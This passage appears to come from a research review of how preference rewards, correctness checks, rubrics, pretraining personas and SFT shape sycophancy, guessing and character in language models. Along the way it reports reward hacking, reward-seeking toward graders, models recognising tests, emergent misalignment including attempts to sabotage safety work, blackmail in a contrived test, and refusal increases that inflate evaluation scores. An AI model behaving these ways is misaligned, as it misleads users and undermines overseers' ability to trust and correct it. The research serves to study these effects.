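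Raters may prefer an agreeing reply because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are a large part of the cause, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* supplies some relevant figures from three datasets of human comparisons. The measure is how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the pair, minus how often it was the less agreeable:

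| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open platform | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. This weakens the claim that raters simply want flattery. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, loosely fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses. The paper also warns that data with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

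Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and part of the score gap may reflect style because the two sets of responses were generated with different instructions. Even without these caveats, correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, so the net effect of a preference reward on sycophancy depends on which prompts a developer trains on.

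*From Preference Data to Personalization* also demonstrates this in actual training, using a judge with a rubric to score a small Llama model's responses during GRPO. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. The average gap in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. This growth is consistent with amplification, but the effect is small for values chosen to produce it, and 20 values picked at random gave gaps in both directions.

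### A penalty for agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

$$\lambda^*=\max\big\{0,\ \beta\log(m_1/m_0)\big\}.$$

They prove that this penalty yields the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. The penalty holds agreement at its starting rate without lowering it. They did not train a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when choosing among several responses.

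The penalty is hard to apply in practice because it requires a detector of agreement that stays reliable while the model optimizes against it. The laboratory also has to identify which prompts contain a false belief. If it knows the user is wrong, it often knows the right answer too, and could reward that directly.

### How much correctness cancels the pull

Suppose a user says that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Before RLHF, the model agrees 30% of the time. The reward model scores agreeing responses 0.5 higher than correcting ones, and the drift penalty is 0.25. At the optimum, the odds of agreement are the old odds times $e^{0.5/0.25}$:

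$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times e^{2}\approx 0.43\times 7.39\approx 3.17,$$

which is an agreement rate of 76%. A score gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters who prefer the agreeing reply only 62% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model. The drift penalty controls how strong. At 0.5 the optimum agrees 54% of the time, and with no penalty at all it agrees every time, however small the gap. The starting point matters just as much: a model that began at 1% would reach only 7%.

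Now add a correctness score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the false one. Give correctness a weight of $w$ and preference a weight of $1-w$. Agreeing now has a net advantage of

$$0.5(1-w)-w=0.5-1.5w,$$

which is zero at $w=1/3$.

| Weight on correctness | Net advantage of agreeing | Agreement at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 76% |
| 0.1 | +0.35 | 63% |
| 0.2 | +0.20 | 49% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 30% |
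| 1/2 | −0.25 | 14% |
| 1 | −1.00 | 1% |

If the preference gap is $g$ instead of 0.5, the pull vanishes at $w=g/(1+g)$, so a gap of 1 would need equal weights. The drift penalty doesn't appear in that formula because it affects how far the model moves, not in which direction. The calculation assumes that every reply that disagrees with the user is correct. If half of those replies make a different error, the break-even weight in this example rises from 0.33 to about 0.42.

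This is the best argument that balance matters, but it depends on both scores applying to the same response. In many published recipes, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and Step 3.5 Flash, each prompt gets only one kind of reward. If the muscle question is one of the chat prompts, the advantage of agreeing stays at 0.5 however many maths problems are in the batch. No recipe could apply both scores to the woman's question about her missed birthday dinner, because it has no correctness score.

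On prompts like hers, verifiable training can affect the model only by carrying over from other tasks, and the theorem doesn't determine the direction of that effect. Rewarding a model for finding errors might make it readier to question a premise. But an ordinary maths prompt, such as a request for the sum of 1 to 40, contains no opinion from the user, so checking the answer neither rewards nor discourages agreement. Prompts in which the user proposes a wrong answer would discourage it, if developers included them. Verifiable training could also act through the factor $p(1-p)$. If it makes a model surer of its facts, the model will agree with fewer false claims to begin with, and a later preference stage will have less agreement to amplify. Both effects are plausible, but the mathematics doesn't establish either.

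### Why a correctness check favours guessing

The case against correctness-only rewards is that they favor guessing over admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer.

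A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a mistake costs $L$ points, answering is worth $p-(1-p)L$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. To make abstention optimal below a chosen confidence $t$, set

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold. Giving a share $t$ of full credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. Suppose a model is 10% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions. Guessing on all of them earns 100 points under plain scoring but loses 800 with a penalty of 1.

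Kalai and colleagues write about tests, and about developers who choose between models by their test scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. In RLVR the connection is much more direct, because the test's scoring rule becomes the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and report that right-or-wrong rewards often worsen calibration.

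GRPO shows how the pressure would work, because it never reinforces an abstention that scores 0. If a model answers a hard question four times, with two abstentions, one wrong guess and one right guess, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Training then reinforces the right guess and discourages each abstention exactly as much as the wrong guess. If both guesses were wrong, all four responses would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

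As arithmetic this is hard to dispute. As a forecast of what training does to a model's honesty, it needs several further assumptions:

- *The training prompts include questions that the model sometimes gets right by luck.* This one probably holds, since laboratories deliberately keep problems that a model solves only some of the time.
- *The model sometimes abstains on those questions.* Reinforcement learning can only discourage what a model actually does in training. If it attempts every maths problem already, the check has no abstentions to penalize.
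- *The habit carries over from maths to facts.* More thinking can turn an unsolved equation into a solved one, so persistence is a reasonable lesson to learn from maths. It won't produce a stranger's birthday. A model could learn to keep trying where trying works without learning to bluff.
- *The reward is what causes the change.* Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at two model sizes, imitating worked reasoning cut abstention about as much as reinforcement learning did.

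A model can guess without sounding sure. A check that extracts only the final answer gives "probably 3 September, but I can't confirm it" the same score as the bare date. If the argument is right, such checks should therefore lead to fewer abstentions, but they should lead to false confidence only if something else, such as the style of the training examples, removes the hedges.

Preference rewards can encourage a model to admit ignorance, but only if the people or models judging its answers value such admissions. Kalai and colleagues point out that WildBench's rubric may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications, even though WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks they reviewed that gives partial credit for uncertainty.

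### From many checks to a habit of seeking reward

In the later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues write that language models "are always in exam mode". They recommend stating the scoring rule inside each test question, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere. This remedy works only if the model notices how it will be graded and adjusts. A more worrying argument starts from the same ability and concludes that training on many checkable tasks will favour reward-seeking, which means acting on a belief about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want.

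1. Every checkable task has a grader, and working out what the grader looks for helps a model to score.
2. Training reinforces a task-specific habit on one kind of task only, whereas it can reinforce a general habit on all of them. With 50,000 prompts spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, a trick for one kind gets at most 1,000 chances to pay off, and "find out what the check wants" gets up to 50,000.
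3. On some tasks the check and the request come apart. Code can pass its tests by recognizing the test inputs, for example. There, pursuing the score earns more than doing what the user asked.
4. A habit this general will also appear outside the training tasks, in ordinary conversation.

The opening premise is fairly safe for a capable model, since pretraining text is full of exams, benchmarks and software tests. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, so it can't strengthen reasoning about the grader if the model never does any while solving problems. And when the check is simple and the task is clear, such reasoning may not raise the score.

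The argument that varied tasks lead to reward-seeking is weaker than it looks, because variety favours general habits and reward-seeking is only one of them. Reading the request carefully and doing what it asks is just as general, and it is rewarded on the same 50,000 prompts. Where the check measures exactly what the user wanted, the two habits get the same score, so training favours neither. Their scores differ only on tasks with flawed checks. If those make up 2% of the prompts, then 1,000 prompts distinguish the two habits and the other 49,000 reinforce both.

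The argument therefore depends mostly on how good the checks are, so it applies to reward models as well as verifiable rewards. A reward model is also a grader, and it is easier to exploit than a check that matches the final answer. Verifiable training is still more worrying for two reasons. It now covers many kinds of task, which is the main support for the premise about generality, and laboratories have been willing to run it for much longer, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero and R1. A longer run gives a rare flaw in a check far more opportunity to shape the model.

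Whether a model's habit of attending to the grader would carry over to conversation is an empirical question. The model might learn to do this only in settings that look like tests, much as students do. Chat prompts in the same training mix could teach it to treat conversations differently, or could teach it that conversations have graders too.

If reward-seeking did spread, the model would have no fixed personality. It would be warm or blunt depending on which it thought the grader preferred. A model with the sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues describe has learned to agree, so it will side with the user who thinks muscle turns into fat. But a reward-seeking model would correct that user if it believed the grader was checking facts, and agree if it believed the grader was measuring satisfaction.

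## The view that earlier training and grading criteria matter more

The argument so far is that preference rewards teach a model to agree and correctness checks teach it to guess. Two rival explanations give less weight to the kind of reward. The first is that a model's character mostly forms before training with rewards begins, so rewards only select among existing characters and adjust them. The second is that the grading criteria matter more than whether the reward measures correctness or preference. For example, a judge told to value candour and a judge told to value support both give preference rewards, but they could easily produce opposite habits. If either explanation is right, a developer who changes only the ratio of the two rewards is changing a less important part of training.

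### Choosing a character learned from text

Pretraining text has many kinds of author, including patient teachers, flatterers, con artists and exam candidates. Working out who is writing helps a model predict what comes next. The persona selection model, published in 2026 by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, starts from this idea. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a large cast of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on one narrow behaviour can have broad effects because it changes what sort of character the Assistant is.

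Bayes' rule gives an idealized version. Let $c$ be a character and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the responses that training reinforces on prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Then

$$P(c\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\ \propto\ P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x_i,c),$$

where $P(c)$ is how readily the model played that character beforehand. Suppose there are only two candidates, a careful expert with probability 0.8 and a bluffer with probability 0.2. Asked for an obscure date, the expert would make an unhedged guess 10% of the time and the bluffer 40%. Reinforcing one such guess takes the odds from 4 to 1 in the expert's favour to even, and two more take them to 16 to 1 against.

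Actual training is slower and messier than this, but the arithmetic shows why the ratio could be a poor guide. Both characters would answer 820 if asked for the sum of 1 to 40, so reinforcing that answer a thousand times wouldn't change the odds, while reinforcing a few responses that only one of them would give could change them a lot.

The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then found that reinforcement learning could produce it too. They first trained a model on documents about reward hacking, then rewarded it on tasks with exploitable checks. At about the time the model learned to exploit the checks, it also began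 trying to sabotage safety work. Telling the model during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable reduced this broader misbehavior. Since the checks rewarded the same cheating either way, the reward alone can't explain the difference. The persona selection model offers an explanation, which is that cheating with permission is much weaker evidence of a bad character than cheating without it.

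The theory also suggests that a model that does well on one test of conduct should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, checked this with 33 evaluations of 13 OpenAI models. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is small but more than chance would produce. It fell to 0.063 once the researchers removed the effect of general capability. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, against 15–21% in shuffled data. Something like a shared character probably exists, but much of these models' behavior varies from one kind of test to another.

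### Persona vectors through training

If pretraining supplies the characters, it should leave traces of them inside the base model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that tracks a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for finished assistants. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models and followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint they did the following:

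1. They wrote prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its opposite. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts describe a third person. Alex, who intends to cause harm, finds a neighbour's wallet, and the model continues the story.
2. A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept only those that passed on both.
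3. They averaged the activations at one layer over each group and subtracted, which gives the persona vector $v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$.
4. They added the vector to the activations while the model responded to neutral prompts, and measured how much the trait score rose.

The last step is called steering. It replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the typical size of the activations in the steered model and $c$ sets the strength of the push as a fraction of that size. Scaling by $\mu$ makes the same push comparable across checkpoints whose activations differ in size.

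Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors could already steer the fully post-trained Olmo 3 Instruct, even though their cosine similarity with their final versions was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

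The researchers also steered the Instruct model as it stood after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened only the effect of steering towards impoliteness. DPO weakened the effects of steering towards evil and sycophancy, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. A second open model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results. Most vectors from its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, still worked on the finished assistant, though early vectors for evil had almost no effect.

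Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume", which goes further than their measurements support. The steering effect is the trait score with steering minus the score without it, so it measures how easily someone can induce a trait, and it can fall even as the trait becomes more common. For example, a model might score 5 for sycophancy on its own and 45 when steered, a difference of 40. If more training raises the unsteered score to 20 and leaves the steered score at 45, the difference drops to 25. This looks like suppression, but users now get a more sycophantic model.

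Any model needs some way to represent cruelty and flattery to predict novels and forum arguments well, so an early direction for such a trait doesn't determine the finished model's character. Finding these representations early supports the claim that post-training works with material from pretraining, but it leaves open how much the rewards determine what the model does with that material.

The small effect of RLVR is also only weak evidence that correctness checks don't affect character. That stage of Olmo 3 Instruct also included judged chat prompts, and it came after DPO, which may have left little for RLVR to suppress. A developer choosing a ratio could reasonably conclude that the DPO pairs deserve as much scrutiny as the reinforcement learning mix. Finding out whether either stage changed how often the model flatters people would require examining its responses.

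### Traits copied from a teacher

SFT also comes before reward-based training in most recipes, and it can pass on traits that nobody chose. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report on work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to SFT. They studied three traits of a Gemini model that had gone through SFT but no reinforcement learning: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

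Deleting the training examples that display a trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it. Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher, the model that wrote the example responses. The team found small sets of prompts for which using a different teacher's responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The rest of the original teacher's responses were evidently enough to pass the trait on, and the team still doesn't know which features of the data carry it. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

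These aren't the traits people usually worry about when they balance two rewards, and sycophancy or calibration might not spread the same way. If they do, the view that character forms before the rewards needs qualifying, because the teacher has often been through reinforcement learning itself. Engels and Nanda suggest using this deliberately, by giving a teacher a desired behaviour through reinforcement learning and letting later models inherit it. A laboratory that starts by training on another model's responses may therefore inherit some effects of that model's reward mix before choosing its own. This could matter for DeepSeek-V3.2, which began with SFT on the outputs of specialists trained by reinforcement learning.

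Models with identical earlier training can still become very different when trained on rewards. For *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which he calls mostly a toy project, Zhong (2026) trained the small chat model Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO 60 times. Every run used the same prompts in the same order, mostly questions about the model itself and moral dilemmas. The model scored each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and these scores were the rewards. Before this training, the model always identified itself as Qwen. Trained versions claimed identities ranging from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and one learned to say that its draft deserved full marks. Many claimed to have feelings, although some of those had learned to answer yes to any question.

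Having a 2-billion-parameter model grade itself on such prompts is very different from commercial training. Still, all 60 runs started from the same pretraining and SFT, so earlier training can't have determined the resulting character. Without criteria to keep the reward consistent, small chance differences early in training were probably enough to make the runs diverge.

### What the judge is told to reward

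Meta's rubric experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* kept the same kind of reward and changed only the grading criteria. After training, the small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases when the criteria emphasized a value and 36.93% when they emphasized its opposite.

The rubrics make it fairly clear how this happened. The researchers had Claude Opus write them from a prompt that named the value but didn't mention sycophancy. For supportiveness, it wrote criteria that reward responses that "validate their views" and penalize those that "challenge the user's position". For social harmony, it told the judge to favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Supportiveness produced the largest gap of the 20 values, at 5.98 percentage points. A developer who asked for a supportive assistant could easily get these criteria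 without noticing the problem.

The researchers also trained a model with a value-neutral judge, and that model agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. Compared with this baseline, emphasizing a value raised the rate by 2 points on average, and favouring its opposite lowered it by 1. The gap between the two amounts to about 98 responses on 3,328 test prompts. The team chose the values to produce such a gap, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical one, at least for a model this small and a run this short.

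The experiment had no run with a verifiable reward, so it can't show that grading criteria matter *more* than the kind of reward. It does show that the share of judged prompts doesn't fully describe a training recipe. Adding chat prompts would tend to increase inappropriate agreement under the supportiveness rubric and reduce it under the opposite rubric.

Criteria make a much bigger difference when they describe a character outright. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues wrote a short list of principles for each of eleven personas, including a sarcastic one and a sycophantic one. They first trained small open models with DPO, using a teacher model that acted out the principles to write the preferred responses. They then used SFT on each model's own reflections about its character. All eleven personas came from the same procedure and the same kind of preference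 signal, so the amount of preference training alone could not show whether a model was sarcastic or sycophantic.

Moonshot used written criteria to train Kimi K2, a large commercial model. According to its 2025 technical report, the model itself judges responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. One rule forbids opening a response with praise for the user or the question, and another forbids remarks about how well the response meets the request. Rules this specific are easy to apply and probably quite effective against the phrases they name, but a model that stops saying "good question" can still accept a user's false premise.

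Moonshot acknowledges that the criteria may reward responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because they discourage disclaimers and hedges and favour clear, decisive answers. Criteria meant partly to curb flattery could therefore make the model overconfident. To isolate either effect, researchers would need to compare the model with one trained the same way but without these criteria.

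Moonshot also kept updating the judge during training with results from checkable prompts, so correctness checks could shape chat responses through the judge even though no chat prompt had its own check. Counting prompts by reward type would not measure this influence.

### Rewarding good traits directly

The strongest evidence that grading criteria matter comes from OpenAI. Jagadeesh and colleagues listed fifteen traits they wanted, such as truthfulness, corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight) and being open about one's assumptions and uncertainty. A language model then generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, from medicine to creative writing, in which showing the trait takes some judgement. In one, truthfulness requires correcting an unsupported medical claim. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

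The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. The baseline used the standard mixture throughout, with the same starting point and the same amount of computation. They also ran three variations. Two changed which conversations made up the 5%, and one kept the conversations and changed only the reward:

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward favoured | Evaluations | Result against the baseline |
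|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | The traits | 53 on alignment, safety and health | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53; significantly worse on 3 |
| All but health and science | The traits | 10 on health and mental health | Gains similar to those of the full version |
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | 19 outside health | Better on 17; significantly worse on 1 |
| All twelve domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | 10 representative ones | No significant improvement |

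The last row is the most informative for choosing a ratio. On those 10 evaluations, the trait reward produced 7 significant improvements and the general reward produced none. The prompts alone don't explain the gains, a possibility that most comparisons of rewards leave open. The health-only run also fits the persona selection model well. Good conduct in medical conversations carried over to coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, where the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

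The 5% also did not visibly reduce ability. The model trained on traits scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on a set of graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark. This should somewhat reassure developers who worry that conversations about character displace useful maths problems, at least at a 5% share.

Some of the trait-trained model's improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. On a test of emotional reliance, the model scored perfectly but refused 40% of the time, up from 7%. The researchers therefore compared only cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average, but seven of the 20 tested the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the published figures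 average to a gain of about 6 points. The gain was roughly zero on the tests for scheming and for deception in the model's reasoning, so more refusals could account for much of the apparent progress on those two.

Reward-seeking is harder to rule out, because a model that had learned to recognize tests and work out what the grader would reward would also improve on many evaluations. The researchers therefore looked at the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which should look less like tests. The new model beat the baseline on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 9.1 across all 53. Those 16 may have had less room for improvement, but a smaller gain would also be expected if part of the effect depended on the model recognizing a test. The researchers accept that their results don't exclude this.

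The trait-trained model was also harder to prompt into bad behaviour than the baseline. When the researchers told both models to play a bad doctor, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved by about the same amount when told to play a careful doctor, so the training hadn't made the model less responsive to instructions in general. In a separate test, the trait-trained model kept more of its good behaviour after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. But that test compared it with a model that had had no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same effect.

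These results don't show that the ratio is irrelevant. Going from no trait conversations to 5% changes the mix, and OpenAI reports no other share, so these runs can't show whether 1% would have been enough or 20% better. OpenAI also has not published the standard mixture that made up the other 95%. Both rewards in the key comparison applied to open-ended conversations, so, as in Meta's experiment, the comparison is between grading criteria rather than between rewards for being liked and rewards for being correct.

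An open replication is clearer about the ordinary reinforcement learning data in the mix, but it makes the result less certain. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used public environments with verifiable rewards for this data and wrote their own trait conversations. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses to each. The model improved on traits in domains left out of training, did better on alignment benchmarks and became harder to corrupt with a persona prompt. A few thousand prompts were enough to measurably change a model of this size.

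On two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, the effects were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve on these traits. They haven't tested either explanation, but if they are right, giving such conversations a larger share of the mix would do little for the newer models, because the added data would be no better and the models would still have less room to improve.

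## At which training stage sycophancy appears

If preference rewards are the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become clearly more sycophantic during its preference stage, but if earlier training matters more, most of the sycophancy should be present before that stage begins. Some open models allow a direct test because their developers release a checkpoint after each stage.

Earlier measurements disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. As Yao and colleagues recount, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models but plenty in later instruction-tuned ones.

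### Three model families, one checkpoint at a time

Yang and colleagues made the most complete set of measurements, running SycEval, the Perez opinion tests and ELEPHANT on every main checkpoint of three model families. Two of them, Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The third, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, used a method closely related to DPO and had no RLVR stage.

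SycEval used 500 school maths questions and 500 medical ones. Whenever a model answered correctly, another model wrote arguments for a particular wrong answer. Four of these objections came after the model's answer, and four others came before the question in a new conversation. The SycEval score is the share of these attempts that turned a right answer into a wrong one. The ELEPHANT score averages how often a model validates emotions in open-ended advice, how often it is indirect in that advice, how often it validates people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and how often it accepts doubtful assumptions.

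The table gives the scores in per cent, with the change from the previous checkpoint in brackets.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final (RLVR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 (−17.9) | 63.8 (+3.3) | 67.9 (+4.1) |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 (−8.1) | 45.1 (−5.8) | 45.7 (+0.6) |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 (+8.0) | 81.8 (+2.2) | 93.5 (+11.7) |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 (+12.7) | 92.0 (+7.2) | 93.5 (+1.5) |
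| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 (+31.0) | 87.9 (+4.0) | 86.8 (−1.1) |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 (+27.0) | 73.7 (−0.8) | 74.0 (+0.3) |

Most of the social sycophancy that ELEPHANT measures appears during SFT. Olmo 3 validated the user's feelings in 26% of its replies to open-ended advice questions before SFT and in 84% afterwards. People did so in 19% of their replies. The 26% figure is rough because only about a third of the base model's replies were coherent and addressed the question. Among those, the rate was 47%, still well below the 84% after SFT.

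SmolLM3 fits the same pattern. Preference training lowered its SycEval score by 5.4 points and its ELEPHANT score by 2.4, and left its agreement with opinions unchanged. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT largely establish sycophancy, and that preference training plays a secondary role.

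Their headline figure is that the SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of the preference-trained models. On the opinion tests, this somewhat overstates how much of the sycophancy was present after SFT, because a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. If we count only the score above that baseline, the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 had 83% of the sycophancy measured after DPO, while that of Olmo 3 had only 68% of the final model's. Most of the remaining increase in Olmo 3 came from the last stage.

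### The rise in the final stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the training stage after DPO increased sycophancy more consistently than DPO did. Across six comparisons for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, this final stage raised the score in five and DPO in four. The average change was 2.9 points for the final stage and 1.7 for DPO.

This doesn't show that verifiable rewards are worse than preference rewards. Most of the final-stage average comes from Olmo 3's 11.7-point rise on opinions, and without it the average falls to 1.1. Tülu 3's increases of 0.6 and 0.3 are well within the margin of error. The count also depends on which ELEPHANT rates one averages. The published average covers four of the seven that Yang and colleagues measured for open-ended replies. With all seven included, DPO and the final stage each raise both models' ELEPHANT scores, but never by more than 1.5 points. The final stage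 seems to have had little effect on Tülu 3 and a large effect on one kind of sycophancy in Olmo 3.

Olmo 3 changed more than Tülu 3, possibly because its "RLVR" stage included judge-scored chat, which Tülu 3's final stage lacked. The judge may have rewarded replies that went along with the user. But such a judge would probably also have made Olmo 3 more flattering in personal advice, and the model became slightly less so. On ELEPHANT, it validated people who were in the wrong in 88% of cases before the final stage and 82% after it.

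Another possibility is that training on problems with definite answers teaches a model to look for the answer that the prompt implies. A typical opinion item describes Mark, a language researcher who disagrees that work on interpreting models is on the wrong track, and then asks whether the model agrees with a nearly identical claim. A model that treats this as a puzzle will take the view in Mark's biography as the answer. Olmo 3's agreement rose by 17.8 points on politics and 12.7 on language research, but only 4.7 on philosophy, where it was already at 90%.

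SmolLM3 provides some support for this explanation. When Hugging Face trained it on worked reasoning before SFT, its agreement with opinions rose from 71% to 96%, but its SycEval score fell from 66% to 25% and it validated users' feelings slightly less often. The model learned this reasoning by imitation, and this checkpoint mixes its reasoning into its replies, which makes the ELEPHANT comparison unreliable. Still, practice at reasoning might increase agreement with opinions without making a model more flattering in general.

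Tülu 3 also had less room to rise, because it was already at 92% on opinions after DPO. Its final stage closed 19% of the remaining distance to 100%, while Olmo 3's closed 64%, so a ceiling probably explains only part of the difference. The two models also differ in their base model and in the data for every later stage, so comparing them can't isolate the judge's effect.

Rewarding correctness doesn't necessarily teach a model to defend correct answers. Olmo 3's rise in sycophancy on SycEval in the final stage came entirely from maths, where it abandoned correct answers 7.1 points more often, while the medical rate fell by 0.6 points. This isn't very surprising, since ordinary maths training doesn't include attempts to talk the model out of its answer.

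When training prompts include user pressure, a correctness reward can reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used GRPO on true-or-false questions in which a user pushes a view. Their reward needs no answer key. Each response includes an answer and a prediction of the answers in the model's other responses, and an answer scores well if it is more common than predicted. This cut the share of answers flipped by user pressure from 23% to 4%, and an ordinary correctness reward did about as well. The important difference from standard RLVR is probably that the prompts include user pressure.

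### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

SycEval also pools claims that come before the question with objections that come after the answer, so its scores don't show the difference between the two. Yao and colleagues tested these separately on 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including Tülu 3 and the older Olmo 2. They used multiple-choice questions, so they could read the model's probability for each option directly.

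Suppose the model prefers answer $a$ and the user suggests a wrong answer $x$. The model's lead is

$$\text{lead}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)},$$

and the push of a suggestion is the amount by which it reduces that lead. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 60% and the wrong one 20%, which is a lead of 1.1. A push of 1.5 is enough to change its answer. After post-training, the model might give them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A push of 2.5 would then leave the answer unchanged, although the user has influenced this model more.

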